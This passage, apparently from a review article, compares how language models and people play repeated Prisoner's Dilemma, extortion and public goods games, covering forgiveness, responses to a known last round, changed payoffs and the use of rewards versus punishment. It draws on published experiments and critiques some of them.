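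| Model | Prompt with one past round | Prompt with two past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Never (1 point per round) | Never (1 point per round) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never (2.5 points per round) | Never (1.75 points per round) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 rounds on average | Never (1 point per round) |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 rounds on average | 5.7 rounds on average |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 rounds on average | 1.2 rounds on average |

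"Never" describes only the observed frequencies. If a model's true rate of cooperation after a defection were a few percent, its copies could eventually return to cooperating.

Seeing an extra round of history changed the outcome for most of the models, so a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round, doesn't fully describe them. When Gemini saw only a round of mutual defection, it cooperated in 42% of its answers. When it also saw the round before, it cooperated only if both players had cooperated in that earlier round, so an accidental defection between two copies leads to permanent defection. Two copies of Claude fall into a four-round cycle in which they alternate between mutual defection and one copy exploiting the other, and they take turns as the exploiter. Two copies of Llama return to cooperation within two rounds.

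These traces are calculations, but accidents can have similar effects in real games. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds and reversed 10% of their moves at random. The models did not know how long the game would last. In one game, two copies cooperated for a few rounds until one defected deliberately to test the other. They then copied each other's moves out of step, much like two tit-for-tat players, and both defected in every round from round 20 onwards.

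After a round of mutual defection, copies with no special instructions returned to cooperation only 9% of the time when they could not communicate, and 22% of the time when they could exchange messages. In one game with messages, a model announced that it was defecting in that round but hoped both would cooperate afterwards, and both did. Copies that the researchers had told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, so their messages were far less informative.

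### GPT-4 and the single defection

The best-known result on forgiveness comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (submitted in 2023, published in 2025). They used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 and told the models the game would last ten rounds. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against this program, GPT-4, the largest model they tested, cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest.

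This was the highest-scoring response to that program. GPT-4 scored nothing in the first round and 10 points in each of the next nine, for a total of 90, whereas returning to cooperation would have scored 72. But GPT-4 could not have predicted with certainty that the program would keep cooperating, and this approach would have scored poorly against a partner that retaliated.

To check that the result did not depend on the wording, Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, tried different cover stories and ran longer games. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions. When the researchers told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start. It resumed cooperation only when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In the earlier research that inspired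 this test, the same information made people more forgiving.

Some later models refuse to forgive a partner's defection, as GPT-4 did, but others forgive. Pal and colleagues' two-round prompts include a close equivalent of Akata's test, in which the partner first defected while the model cooperated, and then the model defected while the partner cooperated. GPT-4o never returned to cooperation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 6% of its answers. GPT-5 cooperated half the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 always did. The two studies differ in payoffs and in whether the model knew the length of the game, so comparing them does not show whether OpenAI's models became more forgiving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

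### Tournaments against many strategies

Whether forgiveness raises a player's score depends on the other players. Pal and colleagues calculated how the five inferred strategies would score against each other and against copies of themselves in games averaging 100 rounds. Only Gemini's occasional defection in the first round disrupted cooperation. GPT-4o's grim trigger averaged 2.85 points a round against Gemini, whereas Claude's rule averaged 2.98 because it did not punish the defection forever. The researchers ran 15 such tournaments, using strategies inferred from prompts with different payoffs, stopping probabilities and wording. Claude came first in 12 of them. However, no opponent in the main tournament always defected, and one that did could have exploited Claude repeatedly.

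Payne and Alloui-Cros tested models against less cooperative opponents in tournaments with ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperative players. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and in one tournament they died out. Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to return to cooperation after a defection by either side.

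Claude's forgiveness and Gemini's readiness to exploit appear in both studies. OpenAI's models are less consistent. GPT-4o mini was too trusting in these tournaments, while the larger GPT-4o followed grim trigger in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their seven tournaments only once, and Claude took part in just one, so there is limited evidence that each company's models have a distinctive style.

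A larger tournament offers less reliable evidence. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched unnamed models against 240 known strategies, repeating each pairing 20 times. They report an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round" for the models but do not explain how a player can win more than once in a round. They also had ten people and their best model play an opponent that changed strategy halfway through, but their accounts of the results conflict. In their results table, the model adapted in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4, but elsewhere they describe the models as slower. They also describe people as more cooperative after the change, while the table gives 62% for people and 67% for the model.

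### Extortionate and generous partners

An opponent can also exploit a player without always defecting. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested how people respond to such an opponent. Sixty German students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. They didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

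Half of the students faced an extortionate program, which started by defecting and never cooperated in the round after the student defected. When the student had cooperated, the stronger version cooperated only 69% of the time if it had also cooperated in that round and 54% of the time if it had defected. The other half faced a generous program, which started by cooperating, always cooperated after the student did, and sometimes cooperated even after the student defected.

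These programs use zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. For the extortionate programs it is

student's payoff − P = s × (program's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and s is 1/3 for the stronger program and 2/3 for the milder one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a student who always cooperated with the stronger extortioner would earn 1.91 points a round, and the program would earn 3.73. The student gains 0.91 over mutual defection, and the program gains three times as much. A student who always defected would earn 1, and so would the program. Steady cooperation therefore pays best, although it leaves the student far behind.

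Many of the students resisted the extortionate programs. They cooperated with them 34.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous one. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often reduced their own earnings by about 1.1 euro cents a round and the program's by 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues consider this refusal to cooperate a form of costly punishment. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

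Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five language models play the same four opponents, with each model playing 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent. Their first measure, which they call regime discrimination, is the model's cooperation rate with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. Their second, the drop in cooperation after exploitation, is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which only the opponent defected. A player that always cooperates scores zero on both.

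| Player | Type | Discrimination between opponents | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| People (Hilbe and colleagues) | – | 0.34 | – |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models (chat models without the extra training that reasoning models receive) tolerate exploitation. Llama cooperated more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones, and more after an opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

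They conclude that reasoning models, by contrast, pursue short-term gain. In its written reasoning, Qwen often assumed that the opponent would cooperate with some fixed probability p. Cooperating would then earn 3p on average and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how defecting affects what the opponent does next. Against the extortioners, the reasoning models mostly ended up close to mutual defection.

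People also cooperated little with extortioners, so a low rate of cooperation with them need not mean that a model is short-sighted. DeepSeek distinguished between the two kinds of opponent almost exactly as much as people did, and Qwen did so more. Gemma and Llama, which the researchers describe as passively compliant, were further from human behavior.

These measures show whether a model responds to exploitation as people do, and a high score does not mean that the model plays well, either. People accepted lower earnings to punish exploitation. In a long game, steady cooperation earns the most against all four opponents, so a player interested only in points would treat them alike and score close to zero on these measures. A player that always defected would also score zero.

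The comparison between the two types of model includes only three small reasoning models and two small instruction-tuned ones, and Olmo's scores are closer to Gemma's than to those of the other reasoning models. Jung and colleagues also told the models that the game would last exactly 30 rounds, whereas Hilbe and colleagues' participants did not know how long their game would last. A known ending gives a player another reason to defect, and may have lowered cooperation in models that took it into account. Reminding Qwen about the long run raised its discrimination score to 0.80, so its low cooperation with some opponents was at least partly due to the prompt.

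## How models respond to the end of the game and to changed payoffs

People with some experience of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon and when defecting pays more. Both changes weaken the incentive to cooperate, so a model that is trying to score points should respond to them too. Pal and colleagues tested this by repeating the questions they had used to infer the strategies of their five models.

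### A stated chance of stopping

The researchers added a sentence to their original prompt saying that the interaction would end after each round with probability w. They set w at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when w is at most 0.5, and it is risk dominant up to 0.4. A player should become less tolerant of defection as w rises.

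Claude Sonnet 4 followed Forgiver at every value of w, defecting only after a partner had exploited it. Llama 3.3 followed grim trigger almost perfectly at every value. It had been more generous under the original prompt, so the new sentence made it stricter, whatever the value of w. GPT-4o always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, but its cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell without a clear pattern.

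GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did adjust. The table shows how often they cooperated in the situations that changed most. Pal and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures for Gemini, so the table gives ranges for that model.

| Stopping probability | GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | GPT-5, after mutual defection | Gemini, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 98% | 74–90% |
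| 0.2 | 78% | 100% | 50–60% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 64% | 20–46% |

GPT-5 became less forgiving but still opened with cooperation at least 98% of the time. Only Gemini, like experienced people, became less willing to start cooperating. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama were more like beginners, whose first moves hardly depend on the chance of further rounds. But these models always cooperated, while the beginners in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment did so only about half the time.

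Ignoring the length of the game hurts some strategies but not others. Llama's grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four values of w, so it did not need to change. Claude's rule becomes easier to exploit as games get shorter. An opponent that always defects against it averages 3.01 points a round at w = 0.01 and 3.67 at w = 0.5, while a cooperator gets 3. Pal and colleagues also tested a million random memory-one strategies against Claude's rule. The share that earned more than the rule earns against itself was 2% at w = 0.01, 22% at 0.1, 50% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.5.

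GPT-4, an older model, reacted far more strongly. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata's team found that it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small stopping probability.

### The price of cooperation

Pal and colleagues then went back to a game of "several rounds" and changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection x, defecting against a cooperator 10 + x, and cooperating with a defector 0. In this version, a player who cooperates gives up x points so that the partner gets 10. The researchers tried every whole number from 0 to 10, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma from 1 to 9. The threshold for cooperation is simple here:

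δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = x / 10.

At x = 9, cooperation therefore requires a continuation probability of at least 0.9. The table shows cooperation rates at low, medium and high values of x.

| Model | First round, x = 1 | x = 5 | x = 9 | After mutual defection, x = 1 | x = 5 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 80% | 10% | 72% | 2% | 0% |
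| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 96% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% | 74% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 38% |

As theory predicts, four of the five models became less forgiving when the payoff parameter x increased. GPT-4o changed abruptly, from close to win-stay lose-shift at x = 1 to nearly pure grim trigger at x = 2, while GPT-5 changed gradually. Llama was erratic. In the round after a partner exploited it, it cooperated 26% of the time at x = 2, 60% at x = 3 and 10% at x = 5.

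Gemini was again the only model whose first move depended strongly on the incentives. Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same dependence in people when they varied the reward for mutual cooperation. The other models' steady first-round cooperation may still be reasonable, since "several rounds" could mean a long game.

Claude's rule is harder to justify when x is high. An opponent that always defects against it alternates between earning 10 + x and x, an average of 5 + x per round. This is more than the 10 points from mutual cooperation whenever x is above 5. At x = 9, the opponent would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5. Claude changed its rule only at x = 10, where players earn no more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Its only change was to continue defecting after both players had defected.

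### A known last round

In a known last round, defecting is the better choice whatever a player expects the partner to do, because it scores more against either move and the partner can't retaliate later. Defecting earlier makes sense only for a player who expects the partner to defect soon anyway, so backward induction depends on what each player thinks the other will do.

Pal and colleagues had their models play games of exactly ten rounds, one for each of the 15 possible pairings, including self-play. The prompt gave the game's length, the current round number and every earlier move. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama cooperated in every round of every game. In all of its games, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Against a model that cooperated to the end, GPT-5 scored 32 points and the other model scored 27. Each would have scored 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

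None of the models defected before the last round, but this is not necessarily a failure of reasoning. If a partner never defects first but would retaliate, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. Four of GPT-5's opponents played this way. GPT-5 could have gained by defecting in round nine only against a copy of itself.

People also learn to defect in the last round, as GPT-5 did. In the later games of Embrey and colleagues' sessions, only 3.6% of students cooperated in the last round. Affonso, citing earlier research, gives a range of 10 to 20%. By either figure, the four models that always cooperated in the last round were much further from human behavior than GPT-5 was.

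Affonso's ten-round games also had an announced ending, and models from different companies responded to it very differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100% of the time in the first round and 57% in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ended at 56% and 59%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to zero in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

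Affonso compares the Gemini 3 pattern to a well-known theory of reputation, in which a player cooperates to keep the partner's trust and exploits it at the end. The result is convincing because retaliation cannot explain such a sudden drop in cooperation. If the model were only retaliating, every opponent would have had to defect in round nine.

The 57% for Claude is harder to interpret. The larger models' scripted opponents included some that defect a great deal. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected. If 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would give

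0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57%.

Opus 4.6 may therefore have played the last round like any other, cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors. That would match how Claude Sonnet 4 played in Pal and colleagues' games, where it cooperated to the end and no partner defected before the last round. The figure also pools several kinds of game, so it does not measure quite the same thing as the human rates.

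### Long and short matches

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the expected length of the game in their evolutionary tournaments. Most tournaments started with two copies of each strategy and model, for a total of 24 players, and ran for five phases. After each phase, they divided each strategy's average score per move by the average across strategies, squared the result, and set the strategy's number of copies for the next phase in proportion to it.

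The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and stated the probability that the match would end after each round (10%, 25% or 75%). Matches therefore lasted about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average. The table shows how often the models cooperated in the five tournaments that differed only in which models played and how likely the match was to end after each round.

| Google and OpenAI models | Chance of ending | Google | OpenAI |
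|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the continuation probability is 0.25, half the minimum at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. Against a grim-trigger partner, steady cooperation would earn an average of 4 points, while immediate defection would earn 5.33. Gemini's switch to defection was therefore correct, and GPT-4o mini moved slightly in the wrong direction. By the fifth phase, Gemini had grown from 2 copies to 16, and the only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

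Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "strategically ruthless" and describe the cooperativeness of OpenAI's models as catastrophic in hostile conditions. For the newer models, both descriptions rest mainly on the 75% tournament. In the 25% tournament, the number of copies of each strategy never changed. In the 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini gained a copy while Gemini stayed at two. Gemini also cooperated 92.5% of the time in a tournament of long matches against GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two programs. Even in the 75% tournament, Gemini and GPT-4o mini had similar average scores, 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, so extinction under this selection rule does not imply a large gap in points.

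The difference in tolerance is more consistent. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 3.4% to 1.7% after being exploited and from 20% to 13% after exploiting a partner. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose from 16% to 19% after being exploited and from 33% to 56% after exploiting a partner.

The models wrote a short rationale for every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a random tenth of them. Among the rationales on which the two agreed, 65% of those from Google's models mentioned the length of the game when it had a 10% chance of ending, 55% when the chance was 25%, and 99% when it was 75%. For OpenAI's models, the share fell as the chance of ending rose, from 58% to 43% to 30%, although the last figure comes from only ten rationales.

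In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 rationales. Only one of these led to cooperation, and it contained an arithmetical error. Gemini calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct average is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3 rounds, while dividing by the chance of continuing, 0.25, gives four. Cooperating would have been reasonable in a four-round match. In one of its rationales, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the 75% chance of ending but still cooperated, reasoning that cooperation could "potentially lead to more cooperative rounds if the game continues".

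### A new partner every round

Players in a long game can also change partners often, so that each relationship is short. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had people in Brussels play 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with a different partner each round. Participants did not know how many rounds there would be. The screen showed them their own move and their partner's move from the previous round, even if they had since changed partners.

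Changing partners removes most of the reward for cooperating, because the person who benefits will probably not be the player's next partner. People cooperated much less when partners changed, at a rate nearly 28 percentage points lower than with a fixed partner. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that fixed pairs mostly either both cooperated or both defected, and then repeated their last move. With changing partners, mutual defection was the most common outcome.

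Gao and Raffo compared five small models with these people, and none showed a drop of similar size. Gemma's drop was the largest, at 5 points, while Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed.

However, their experiment did not closely replicate the human one. In the condition with changing partners, a model with a memory played against one without, and the researchers simply told the one with a memory that its opponent would change. They also withheld the opponent's past moves, whereas the people in Brussels saw the most recent move. Gao and Raffo ran each condition once and did no statistical tests, so they cannot separate the effect of changing partners from ordinary variation between runs. The result is also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, because it comes from small open models.

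The models' scores make it harder to say that they played badly. Qwen always cooperated with supposedly changing partners and earned 300 points, while people averaged 157. A single defector among such partners would have earned 400. Not responding to the incentive to defect therefore lowered an individual player's score, but the group did well when no one responded to it.

### A mistake or a norm of fair dealing

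The move alone doesn't show why a model cooperates in the last round. The model may have overlooked that no round follows, or it may be following a norm of fairness, under which a partner who has cooperated nine times deserves cooperation in return even if defecting would bring a higher payoff.

Pal and colleagues ran a test that helps show whether models cooperate because they follow a norm or because they fail to see that defection has the higher payoff. They told the models that the game had a single round and that there would be no further interaction with the other agent. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials, Gemini in 42 and Llama in none. Claude and GPT-4o therefore do not follow a norm of cooperating with everyone, and they can choose the move with the higher payoff when the prompt makes it obvious that the game won't continue. They may still follow a narrower norm of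 not betraying a cooperative partner. Llama could be following the broad norm or failing to see that defection has the higher payoff.

When the prompt included "Maximize your own number of points", Claude stopped cooperating even after a round of mutual cooperation, which is evidence against a firm norm of cooperation. That game had "several rounds", and always defecting is a poor way to earn points over several rounds with a partner who reciprocates. A player who understood the incentives would cooperate early and defect at the end. Claude defected from the start when told to maximise its points, and cooperated to the end of the ten-round game when it had no such instruction. It seems to have switched between two fixed rules without working out how the length of the game affected the best strategy.

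A mistake is the more likely explanation for GPT-4o mini's cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros had told it to maximise its score, and in the rationale quoted above it justified cooperation as a way to gain from later rounds that would probably never be played. Affonso reports that the larger Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, which fits better with following a norm, but allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. Such statements may not reflect what caused the choices.

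A cleaner test would combine two of Pal and colleagues' prompts. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, the prompt for the tenth would state that there will be no further interaction. If Claude then defected, it probably hadn't noticed in the original games that the tenth round was the last. If it still cooperated, researchers could first ask which move would earn it more, to rule out a misunderstanding of the payoffs, and then tell it that the other player is a program whose points benefit nobody. This should make Claude cooperate much less if it was following a norm of fairness towards others, but not if it had misunderstood that the round was the last.

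## Contributions, rewards and punishment in groups

In a two-player game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting, which hurts the partner who defected first. This is harder in a group, because a member who stops contributing also hurts the members who gave a lot. Some experiments therefore let members pay to lower or raise the earnings of particular others. People can keep contributions high this way, mainly by punishing those who give little. In a similar experiment with language models, one model contributed as much as people did, but it relied almost entirely on rewards.

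### Two groups to choose from

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a design that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had used with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.

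Every player then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these on one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 away. In a group of n members, someone who contributes g tokens earns

Each player's payoff is (20 − g) + (1.6 / n) × (total contributions) + 20 − (tokens spent on sanctions) + (reward tokens received) − 3 × (punishment tokens received), where g is the player's contribution and n is the number of players in the group.

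If all seven players join the same group and contribute everything, the pool of 140 tokens grows to 224 and each player receives 32. Adding the 20 tokens each player did not spend on sanctions brings individual earnings to 52. If nobody contributes, each player earns 40. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the member who gave it, so a member earns more by free-riding unless sanctions remove that advantage.

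The copies could not exchange messages. They could see what the others had contributed and punish low contributions, but the experimenters reshuffled the players' labels every round, so a copy could not recognize a free rider from an earlier round. The prompt described the rules but gave the models no goal.

### How people reach high contributions

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) presents a replication alongside the results of the original experiment, in which 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12.

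| Original experiment with people | Sanctioning group, first round | Other group, first round | Sanctioning group, last round | Other group, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, most participants avoided the sanctioning group, and those who joined it earned less. Gürerk (2007) explains in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* that committed contributors punished free riders harshly in the early rounds. This was expensive, but it made the group more profitable later, and most of the other participants joined it. By the end, members hardly needed to punish anyone because the threat was enough.

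The earnings in the table support this account. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment token destroys four: one from the punisher and three from the target. Average earnings in the sanctioning group should therefore be

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens spent per member).

In the first round, members earned 39.2 tokens. With the same contributions and no punishment, they would have earned 47.8, which implies about two punishment tokens per member. In the last round, they earned 51.4 out of a possible 51.6, which implies about one punishment token for every 20 members.

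Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities, using the original software and instructions. In five of the cities, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group earned more in the last round, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of participants in the sanctioning group in the last round ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. Participants were less wary of sanctions at the start than those in the original study, and in every city more than half chose the sanctioning group in the first round.

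### What the models did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four chat models and three of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They ran o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives averages over all rounds, except for the human share for the sanctioning group, which comes from the end of the original experiment.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings |
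|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
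| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Llama contributed slightly more than people, and every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. The human average of 18.3 probably covers only members of the sanctioning group, since all participants together contributed about 9 tokens in the first round and about 18 in the last. The models' averages include both groups. This difference hardly matters for Llama, which almost always chose the sanctioning group, but it makes the comparison less fair to models that often chose the other group.

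Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over time. The four chat models established high contributions and maintained them. Contributions by o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini stayed at around 10 tokens whatever happened. At high effort, o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection, as did o1-preview.

The evidence for this last pattern is thin. The researchers ran most models five times but could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, the only two models in the unstable category. The seven players in a run were copies of one model reacting to each other, so a single run shows only one way a group could develop.

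Some of the reasoning models earned less than they would have by doing nothing. At high effort, o3-mini averaged 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 each player would have earned if all seven had never contributed or sanctioned. With its contributions but no sanctions, it would have averaged 47.5, so it must have lost more than 10 tokens a round to punishment. Punishment did not stabilize contributions here as it had among people.

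The contrast between Llama and o1-mini held when the researchers changed the game, although they ran each variation only once. Llama contributed at least 86% of its tokens in every version. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which makes contributions more valuable to the group, o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46% of its decisions.

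All these models date from 2024 or January 2025, and the researchers ran the experiments between January and March 2025. The results describe the first generation of reasoning models, and later ones may behave differently.

### Rewards and a determined free rider

Llama and people contributed almost the same amounts but used very different sanctions. This is possible because sanctions matter most when someone is tempted not to contribute. If every member is willing to contribute, a group can have a full pool whether it rewards, punishes or does neither. None of the chat models ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so their groups never had a serious free rider. GPT-4o mini contributed generously even though it chose the group without sanctions about 40% of the time.

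Suppose six of seven members contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing. Before any sanctions, the free rider earns 67.4 tokens and the others earn 47.4 each. The free rider would have earned 52 by contributing, so it gains 15.4 tokens by free-riding. If each of the others spends one token on punishing it, the free rider loses 18 tokens and ends up with 49.4, less than it would have earned by contributing.

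Rewards cannot reduce what the free rider earns. If the six contributors reward only one another, they pass the same tokens around and still average 47.4, while the free rider keeps 67.4. They could promise rewards to anyone who contributes, but persuading the free rider would take at least 15.4 tokens a round, or about 2.6 from each of the six. If every member rewarded every other contributor at this rate, each would give away 15.4 of their 20 tokens every round. A member who contributed but gave no rewards would then earn 67.4 as long as the others kept giving them, so the rewards would create a new temptation to free-ride.

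A group that relies on rewards could therefore work well when its members are willing to contribute, but a determined free rider could easily exploit it. The other members could respond by contributing less, but this would hurt the whole group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also question whether the models understand deterrence or just favor positive interactions. A direct test would be to place a program that never contributes among copies of Llama and see whether they start to punish it. In a similar experiment, other researchers put GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 in the same groups.

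Experiments with people support the concern about rewards. Gürerk had participants choose between a group without sanctions and a group that could either only reward or only punish. The group that could only punish did as well as a group that could do both. In the group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell to a low level. Gürerk suggests this happened because contributors mostly rewarded people who were already contributing. In another experiment by Gürerk, team leaders chose between rewards and punishment. Almost all began with rewards, but most later switched to punishment, and cooperation broke down completely in the teams that kept rewards.

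*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (2013) reports a similar difference in an experiment where the sanctions were too small to make cooperation the more profitable choice. Small fines still raised cooperation considerably, while rewards alone had little effect.

Punishment also works only if players respond to it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with people from St. Gallen in a four-player, ten-round public goods game. Without punishment, people's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed level or rose. Allowing punishment raised people's contributions at the end of the game by about 12 tokens out of 20, but slightly lowered the models'. All the models came from one family released in 2024, so it is unclear whether newer models also fail to respond.

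*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that participants in many places also punished people who had cooperated. A model that avoids punishment would not make this mistake. Copies of GPT-4o almost never punished each other, so punishment destroyed hardly any of the group's earnings.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Other arrangements can support cooperation without requiring members to pay for sanctions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. It paired the models in every possible combination, ran each combination three times, and told every model to maximize its own points.

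The models played four games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another was a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less, so each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

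The researchers added one arrangement at a time to each game:

- With repetition, the same players met again with a continuation probability of 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, the other players changed every round, and each player saw their recent records. A fuller version also showed how those players' earlier partners had behaved.
- With a mediator, players could hand over their decision to a program whose rules they all knew in advance.
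- With a contract, players could agree to payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it and defects for a player who delegates alone, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates. A good contract could make each player give 2 points to a partner who cooperates. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each earns 2. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 but gives away 2 and ends up with 1, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

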